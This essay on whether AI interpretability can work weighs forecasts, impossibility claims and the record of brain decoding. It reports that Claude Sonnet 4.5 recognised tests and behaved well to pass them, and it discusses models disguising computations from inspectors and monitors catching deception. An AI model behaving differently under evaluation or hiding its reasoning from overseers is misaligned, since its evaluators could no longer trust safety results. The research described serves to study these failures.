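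A better example came soon after, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0 per cent. According to DeepMind's team, the model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations associated with the belief that it was being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The intervention only partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested and might have had side effects, so 8 per cent is not an exact measure of how the model would behave in normal use. But the researchers had shown, by working with the model's internals, that the original result was misleading.

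The case contradicts the claim that looking inside a large model is useless for safety, but it also supports critics of mechanistic interpretability. The most effective direction came from comparing the model's activity on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This method resembles the representation engineering that Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend more than the search for circuits that they criticise. DeepMind's team says explicitly that the project was not mechanistic interpretability.

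The evidence from 2026 is still limited. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested". For auditing a model, they recommend behavioural tests, probes and investigations by other AI systems. They list circuits among the promising methods for monitoring a model in use, but warn that any such monitor may fail without being noticed on unfamiliar inputs.

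### Models built to be read

Developers could avoid some of these problems by training models that are easier to understand, for example by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. If 1,000 units each connect to all 1,000 units in the next layer, there are a million connections to trace, but only 10,000 if each unit keeps ten.

According to Barez and colleagues, such models perform worse as they become sparser, though making them larger can recover the loss. That is encouraging for small models, but a company that already spends heavily on training would have to spend even more to get the same ability. DeepMind's team sees "no signs" that these techniques will become cheap enough for the most advanced models. Barez and colleagues are more hopeful, but they note that the models in use are still conventional, and they expect that researchers will keep studying those models after training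 for some time to come.

### Open challenges or fundamental barriers?

Barez and colleagues acknowledge that explanations are often incomplete, that the methods scale poorly, and that finding a mechanism doesn't guarantee control over it. They judge these to be "open challenges but not fundamental barriers" and point to active research on each. That researchers consider these problems worth working on doesn't mean they will solve them. Still, the judgment is somewhat more credible because the review is otherwise so critical of the field.

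However, training a transcoder like the one used for Haiku can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model with 9 billion weights, and the review calls doing so for the largest models intractable at present. Cheaper computing would lower this practical barrier. A capable model that learned how people inspect it might also spread out or disguise its computations, and this problem could get worse as inspection methods improve. The review also says that translating a network into terms people understand is "inherently lossy", and that nobody knows how much is lost.

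In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) are optimistic about a different kind of understanding. They expect a theory that resembles physics, while mechanistic interpretability resembles biology. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, since researchers know even the exact rule by which a network learns. As evidence that a theory is emerging, they point to simplified networks whose training mathematicians can solve exactly, and to simple laws that relate a model's performance to its size.

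Such a theory would mostly predict averages. The gas laws can be used to calculate the pressure in a tank without locating any molecule, and a law of learning might likewise predict a model's overall error rate but not which questions it will get wrong. Simon and colleagues accept this, writing that a map as detailed as the world would be of little use. Their case is therefore a reply to people who think deep learning will always be a matter of trial and error. It gives less support to Amodei, whose scanner would have to find a particular fault in a particular model, although the theory might help researchers build better tools for doing so.

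### Forecasts that could fail

Amodei, Nanda, and Hendrycks and Hiscott have not given probabilities for their forecasts. "Bet strongly" might mean 70 per cent to one reader and 95 to another, and Nanda's 99.9 per cent is a standard for safeguards, not his confidence that they will fall short. The forecasts also lack agreed tests. The table lists a possible test for each, but the forecasters have not endorsed the thresholds.

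| Forecast | Deadline | Test | The forecast fails if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: an MRI for AI | 30 April 2035 | Outsiders plant a different hidden fault in each of 20 copies of a leading model and leave 20 other copies alone. One team examines the internals and another can only test behaviour. | The first team identifies fewer than 16 faults, wrongly accuses more than two sound copies, or does no better than the second team. |
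| Hendrycks and Hiscott: the bottom-up search will not work out | 15 May 2030 | Independent researchers compare features and circuits with probes, steering and prompting on safety tasks, using one of the five most capable models on sale. | Features or circuits do best on at least two tasks, and a second group confirms it. |
| Nanda: no highly reliable safeguard | 31 December 2030 | Outsiders run 3,000 independent trials in which a leading model tries to deceive its overseers, mixed with 3,000 honest ones. | Some combination of methods catches every deception and raises no more than 30 false alarms. |

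Amodei's test could also be run on 31 December 2027 to judge whether Anthropic has met its earlier goal. The test includes the second team because finding a fault that anyone could find by talking to the model would not show whether interpretability works.

Nanda's test needs so many trials because 99.9 per cent is a demanding standard. A safeguard that missed one deception in 1,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss (0.999^3000). With 100 trials its chance would be 90 per cent, but a much worse safeguard that missed one in 100 would still have a 37 per cent chance. Nanda makes an exception for breakthroughs, but the test has to ignore that exception because any success could otherwise count as a breakthrough. His forecast is also about superintelligence, so a safeguard that passed with a weaker model would be only partial evidence against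 it.

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Training a model to have a particular fault may leave a single strong trace, whereas a fault that develops during ordinary training could leave many weak ones. A fairer test would include faults that developers found in their own models by other means and kept secret from both teams.

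## How much weight should a forecaster give to a claim of impossibility?

The proposed tests of today's interpretability forecasts have deadlines between 2027 and 2035. Anyone who has to judge a claim of impossibility sooner can only look at how earlier ones turned out. The table covers 19 claims made between the 1940s and 2024. It omits Davidson because he never predicted that decoding would fail.

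| Who and when | What they ruled out or doubted | Main reason | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein, late 1940s | Reading thoughts from brain processes | Perhaps no brain process is correlated with thinking | Refuted as a hypothesis; not testable as a reminder about concepts |
| Delgado, 1969 | Detecting everything a perception means to someone | Meanings come from a person's life history | Not testable |
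| Putnam and Burge, 1970s | By implication, reading the content of every thought from the brain alone | Content depends partly on surroundings | Standing |
| Robinson, 1992 | Interpreting a network's hidden units one by one | Units contain only scraps of signals | Partly refuted |
| Most vision researchers, before 2005 | Telling the angle of lines from an ordinary fMRI scan | Voxels are much wider than columns of cells | Refuted |
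| McNaughton, 2004 | A dictionary of one brain's code that works for another | Codes differ even between rats in the same maze | Partly refuted |
| Walter Freeman, 2004 | Mind reading | Brains are too complex and too diverse | Partly refuted |
| Nicolelis, 2004 | Removing all mystery from the mind | Each person has a private code | Not testable |
| Horgan, 2004 | A "mental telephone" | Each person has a private code | Partly refuted |
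| Iacoboni, 2011 | Reading minds with machine learning | Brains do not work like algorithms | Partly refuted |
| Tallis, 2013 | Seeing thoughts in a brain scan | A thought belongs to a shared world | Partly refuted; not testable if it means everything a thought means |
| Unnamed sceptics, 2017 | Getting at what happens inside a network | None reported | Refuted |
| Farah, 2019 | Decoding complex linguistic thought from scans | The strategy will stall | Partly refuted |
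| Lillicrap and Kording, 2019 | A short, complete explanation of a network trained on a complex task | The network stores too many facts | Standing |
| Park, 2022 | Making powerful AI safe by studying its parts | Some systems have no shortcut to prediction | Standing |
| Ellen, 2022 | Any contribution from interpretability to long-term safety | An AI's effects depend on its surroundings | Not testable |
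| Huth, 2023 | Recovering exact words with his fMRI method | The blood response blends words together | Standing |
| Rainey, 2024 | Recovering meanings instead of labels | Decoders rely on statistical association | Not testable |
| Adolfi and colleagues, 2024 | A fast method that always finds the smallest circuit | The problem is NP-hard | Standing, if P ≠ NP |

Four of the claims cannot be tested. Researchers have refuted three of the other 15, which include Wittgenstein's and Tallis's in their testable forms, and partly refuted seven. Five still stand. The failure rate is 67 per cent if partial refutations count and 20 per cent if they don't.

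Both percentages are less reliable than they look. Most of the evidence against McNaughton, Freeman, Iacoboni, Tallis and Farah comes from Alexander Huth's group, so the tally counts one successful line of research five times. Four of the five claims that still stand date from 2019 or later, and someone may still refute them. The table also makes some pessimists look more certain than they were. Farah called success unlikely, and Lillicrap and Kording wrote only that understanding "may be" impossible.

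### Remembered failures

A larger problem is that people remember a claim of impossibility better when it fails. Horgan noted in 2004 that optimists about the brain's code liked to recall the biologists who had feared that the genetic code was too complex to crack, shortly before Crick and Watson worked out the structure of DNA. He also described how many neuroscientists in the mid-1980s expected cochlear implants to work poorly because the design was crude, but the implants worked well enough for some deaf people to talk on the telephone.

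Claims of impossibility that hold up get less attention than those that fail. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, point out that the law of conservation of energy is also a prediction that no perpetual-motion machine will ever work. That prediction has been right about every such machine, but it seldom appears in lists of things that experts called impossible.

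Suppose experts claim that 20 things are impossible, and ten of those claims prove wrong. Writers later record 90 per cent of the wrong claims but only 30 per cent of the others.

| | Claims made | Claims recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 10 | 9 |
| Survived | 10 | 3 |
| Share that failed | 50% | 75% |

Someone who knew only the recorded claims would think that three-quarters of all impossibility claims fail. At the same recording rates, a true failure rate of 40 per cent would appear to be 67 per cent, the figure for the 15 testable claims above. Nobody knows the real recording rates, because there is no list of the forgotten claims.

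### Optimists who missed their dates

Optimists about mind reading have a poor record too. In January 2009 Marcel Just, a neuroscientist at Carnegie Mellon University, appeared on the television programme *60 Minutes*. According to CBS News' *How Technology May Soon "Read" Your Mind* (2009), his team's program could tell from an fMRI scan which of ten objects someone was thinking about. For the broadcast, it identified all ten items shown to a producer whose brain nobody had scanned before. The interviewer, Lesley Stahl, asked whether a machine would one day read a thought as complex as "I hate so-and-so". Just replied, "Definitely," and predicted it would take "three, five years", settling on five when she pressed him.

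No such machine existed by January 2014, Just's deadline. The story decoder came nine years later, in 2023, and it would still struggle with Stahl's example because it loses names and confuses who is doing what to whom. CBS News' *Scientists are using MRI scans to reveal the physical makeup* describes a return visit ten years after the first. By then, Just's laboratory could recognise emotions and abstract ideas such as gossip and spirituality. He still thought that people would one day read thoughts precisely, but he no longer gave a date. *60 Minutes highlights advances in CMU brain science research* (Kish, 2019) reports that the programme also featured his 2017 study of scans from suicidal young people. The journal has retracted that study.

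Just told Stahl in 2009 that people's brain patterns were similar enough "to identify each other's thoughts". He was right about this, which McNaughton had got wrong. But Just mistakenly treated decoding a sentence as a harder version of the ten-object task. Decoding a sentence requires working out how several ideas fit together, which a program does not have to do when it picks "hammer" from a list.

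In *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* (MIT Technology Review, 2003), Rodney Brooks made a more careful forecast about implants than Horgan's summary suggests. He wrote that by 2020 "we might actually have" wireless internet implants that ordinary people would accept as readily as laser eye surgery. He did not consider a thought-activated Google search a vast leap, because cochlear implants already sent signals into the nervous system and a few paralysed people already controlled computers through implants. He was less careful about sight, wrongly predicting that by 2010 visual implants would help blind people as much as cochlear implants helped deaf people.

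A narrow version of Brooks's forecast came true early. CNN Money (2006) reported that Matthew Nagle, a 26-year-old paralysed man, had learned to move a cursor and play simple games through an implant. Someone who can move a cursor can also search the web, though slowly. But Brooks was writing about healthy people, and few of them want brain surgery just to type less, so an engineer who correctly says the components exist can still be wrong about whether people will use them.

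Facebook set a similar goal in 2017. Fortune's *Facebook is working on some brainy technology* (2017) reports that people with implants could then type eight words a minute. Regina Dugan, who ran the project, wanted people to type 100 words a minute just by thinking, without surgery. She said this sounded impossible but was "closer than you may realize". UploadVR's *Facebook Cancels Head-Mounted BCI Research, Will Focus On Wrist* reports that four years later the company dropped its research on head-mounted brain interfaces and turned to wrist devices. By then, Facebook described its implant funding as a way to find out whether silent typing at that speed was possible at all. The best speech implant averaged only 56 words a minute in everyday use.

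Forecasters also tend to grade themselves generously. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009. When Armstrong and colleagues had nine volunteers assess them, 42 per cent of the assessments were "true" or "weakly true". A review that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 out of 108.

### What is known about expert predictions

The best-known rule about experts and impossibility comes from *Hazards of Prophecy*, by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke (1962). Clarke wrote that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is "very probably wrong". He supported this with anecdotes about the astronomer Simon Newcomb, who "proved" that flight was impossible, and the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who made fun of people who hoped to use the energy in atoms. Clarke did not count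 how often scientists had been right to call something impossible. He also joked that physicists are elderly once they are over thirty, so he may not have meant the rule as a statistic.

Isaac Asimov proposed an exception, quoted in Futility Closet's *Rules of thumb* (2012). He thought that when the public rallies fervently around an idea that elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. He gave no count of cases either, but perpetual motion fits his rule well.

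The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided the problem of selective memory by collecting forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. For almost 20 years, he asked experts to divide ten points among three possible outcomes of a political or economic question, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position (Collins, *Expert Political judgment*). The study covered 82,361 predictions by 284 experts, according to a review of Tetlock's later book *Superforecasting*. About 15 per cent of the events they gave little or no chance happened, and about 27 per cent of the "sure things" did not. Neither years of experience nor access to secret information made a difference (Epstein, 2019, *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*).

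Tetlock disagrees with the many people who cite these results as evidence that experts are useless. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The experts struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, but they did better than chance. In a small follow-up over as long as 25 years, specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders.

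Tetlock's figures also count against Clarke's rule, at least in politics. When the experts said something almost certainly would not happen, they were right 85 per cent of the time. But his questions were about familiar kinds of event, usually within a few years, whereas a claim that nobody will ever read thoughts has no deadline and few precedents.

Armstrong and colleagues studied predictions about AI, which are closer to the claims about decoding. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy. He had no training in the field, but he correctly expected the excitement to fade, and he explained why computers would have trouble with ambiguous language and with context. But he went too far in concluding that researchers could not get past these obstacles and that digital computers offered no direct way to build an intelligent machine. By 2014 computers could beat anyone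 at chess and had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*

The experts of that time did worse. In 1955, four leading people in computing proposed that ten researchers could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues think this plan would have seemed much more reliable than Dreyfus's criticism, because the four had built computers and divided the problem sensibly into parts. The four had underestimated the difficulty by decades.

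The same study analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and experts' predictions were as widely scattered as everyone else's. Experts judge best when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Nobody gets that kind of practice at judging whether something will ever be possible.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about AI and found that most were too cautious. Superforecasters, who have the best record on political questions, were among the furthest off. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a mathematics problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although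 formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent. In July 2025, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in mathematics, which the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) shows the opposite pattern. On this anonymous site, four of the five settled forecasts were too optimistic, including one that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the loudest public predictions, and moderate ones rarely get much attention. Todd drew mainly on surveys and panels, which also include cautious people. He found that company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months usually took six to 18 months.

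Todd's results are a reason to distrust long timelines for AI, but they cover one period of unusually fast progress. Mathematics scores, coding scores and revenue all rose as the same models improved, so the forecasts that missed them were not independent mistakes. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or the size of the economy.

AI systems may eventually make better forecasts of this kind than people do. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers don't yet know how well this success carries over to unusual questions, such as whether anyone will ever explain a large network.

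### Putting a number on "impossible"

To decide how much a claim of impossibility should change a forecast, it helps to compare how often experts make such claims before successes and before failures. The numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose a forecaster starts out giving a project a 40 per cent chance of success. Experts say "impossible" about 40 per cent of the projects that later succeed and 70 per cent of those that don't. Out of 1,000 similar projects:

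| Outcome | Projects | Experts say "impossible" |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 400 | 160 |
| Failure | 600 | 420 |
| Total | 1,000 | 580 |

Of the 580 projects that experts dismiss, 160 succeed. Hearing that a project is impossible should therefore lower the forecaster's estimate from 40 to 28 per cent. The result also depends on the starting estimate. The same claim would lower an estimate of 10 per cent to 6, and one of 70 per cent to 57.

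A second expert who reached the same conclusion independently would lower the 28 per cent to 18, but one who only repeated the first expert's argument would hardly change it. Delgado, McNaughton, Freeman and Nicolelis all argued from the differences between individual brains, so their agreement should count for much less than four separate objections.

For Clarke's rule to hold, an expert's dismissal would have to be evidence that a project will succeed. Suppose "very probably wrong" means that 80 per cent of the projects experts dismiss succeed. Starting from a 40 per cent chance of success, experts would have to be six times as likely to say "impossible" about a project that succeeds as about one that fails. A forecaster could then do well by betting on whatever experts dismissed, but Clarke's anecdotes are far too weak to establish such a pattern.

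Tetlock's forecasting data allow a rough estimate of how much an expert's dismissal should lower the odds. Exactly one of his three outcomes had to happen, so an outcome picked at random had a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. Outcomes that experts had all but ruled out happened 15 per cent of the time. That is odds of about 1 to 5.7, nearly three times lower. The same factor would reduce a project's chance of success from 40 per cent to 19 per cent. This probably overstates what the experts added, because anyone could have seen that some of the outcomes were unlikely.

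The update also depends on the kind of claim. With the same 40 per cent starting point and more invented rates:

| Kind of claim | How often experts make it before a success | How often before a failure | Chance of success after hearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objection to one method | 65% | 70% | 38% |
| General expert judgment | 40% | 70% | 28% |
| Argument that is seldom wrong | 5% | 70% | 5% |

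### Testing a new claim

A forecaster can tell which row a new claim belongs in by examining the argument for it. The claim must first rule out something people could observe, which four of the 19 claims did not do.

The next step is to find the premise the argument depends on, which the claimant may never have stated. Rutherford's doubts about atomic energy depended on the assumption that starting a nuclear reaction would always take more energy than it released. Clarke explains that uranium fission proved to be an exception. The argument that fMRI could not show the angle of a line likewise depended on the assumption that the cells in every voxel balanced exactly, which nobody had measured. An argument that depends on an unchecked premise deserves little more weight than the premise itself.

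Armstrong and colleagues apply this method to the philosopher John Lucas, who argued in 1961 that a theorem by Kurt Gödel rules out artificial intelligence. Gödel had shown that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas thought people could recognise such truths but machines could not. His argument assumes that a working computer program is more like an ideal logical system than like a person, who can function despite often being inconsistent. Computer scientists can investigate that assumption without settling what Gödel's theorem means for the mind.

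A claim of impossibility also deserves less weight if its argument rules out only one route to the goal. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never know what the stars are made of. He was right that nobody could fetch a sample, but astronomers later identified the elements in stars by splitting their light with a spectroscope. Charles Babbage designed a mechanical computer in the nineteenth century but never finished it because nobody could make the parts precisely enough. A dozen years after his death, his biographer expected the machine to remain a theoretical possibility forever, but engineers eventually built computers with electronics instead of cogs.

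Huth's team also succeeded with a different method, comparing predicted scans with real ones instead of trying to unmix the words. Farah's moon-and-tree comparison was explicitly about one method, and she might still be right that this method can't decode complex thought. Huth's own claim about exact words applies only to his method, which is one reason it still stands. Such claims can help researchers choose a method, but they should barely lower a forecast that someone will reach the goal by some means.

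Finally, a forecaster should check whether the argument is about every case or only the worst one. Armstrong and colleagues cite Bruce Edmonds, who used a set of mathematical results to show that no intelligence can outperform all others in every possible situation. A machine could still outperform people in every situation that people ever meet. Similarly, the hardness results for circuits don't show that the networks people train are among the hard ones.

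Worst-case arguments deserve more weight when something makes the worst case more likely. For example, a proof that some networks can defeat every fast inspection matters more if a developer has retrained a model until it passed, or if the model may have learned to hide something, because either process could favor networks that defeat inspection.

### Brains as a guide to networks

Thirteen of the 19 claims concern brains, and these have fared worse than the claims about networks. Eight of the ten testable claims about brains have failed at least partly, compared with two of the five about networks. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the network claims are mostly newer. But the gap is a reason to consider how brains and networks differ before using the record on brains to judge claims about networks.

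Walter Freeman doubted that minds could be read, partly because brains are so diverse, and he extended his doubts to intelligent machines. Huth's team needed about an hour of scanning to adapt its decoder to each new person. But diversity is much less of a problem with machines, because a company can run identical copies of a model on thousands of computers, and an explanation of one copy applies to them all.

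Researchers can also read every number inside a network and save copies throughout training to see when an ability appears. Neuroscientists can do neither with a person. If neuroscientists can still recover the gist of a story from blurred, delayed measurements of blood flow, researchers with a network's exact values should be able to recover at least as much.

However, this advantage makes the record of claims about brains less relevant. Many of the pessimists about brains were wrong about what could be measured, because voxels that seemed too large and a blood response that seemed too slow turned out to carry enough information. Sceptics about networks accept that the weights contain the information but doubt that anyone can turn it into an explanation that is both faithful and usable. Neuroscientists have not solved the equivalent problem for brains. More than 20 years after the first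 decoding studies, they can tell roughly what story someone is hearing but cannot explain in detail how her brain understands it.

Brain decoders also have better labels. Huth's team knew every word of the stories in its training data, and its volunteers thought in concepts that the researchers shared. Nobody has a list of the correct features of a large language model, and people may have no words for some of them. Researchers can partly make up for this by altering a suspected feature and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

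The standard of success differs even more. A brain decoder refutes a claim of impossibility if it reliably beats chance, even when most of the details are wrong, and 99 per cent accuracy would be a major success. A safety check has to work on rare cases, where the same accuracy can be inadequate. Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 out of a million conversations, and a monitor detects 99 per cent of the deceptions while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest conversations. It catches 99 deceptions and misses one, but it also raises 9,999 false alarms, so the people running it would have to investigate about 10,000 conversations, of which only about one in a hundred is deceptive.

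Most volunteers in decoding experiments want the decoder to work, and those who resisted Huth's decoder could defeat it. Researchers can read a network's activations without its cooperation and rerun the same computation as often as they like. But a capable model trained under inspection might learn to represent its plans in a form that inspectors don't recognise, and experiments with cooperative volunteers offer little evidence about how easy that would be to detect.

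Decoding researchers also had the advantage that the human brain did not change between the first studies in 2001 and the story decoder of 2023, so each team could build on earlier findings. AI companies release new models several times a year and sometimes change the design. Some interpretability methods carry over from one model to the next, but a team that needs two years to explain a model may finish after its developer has replaced it.
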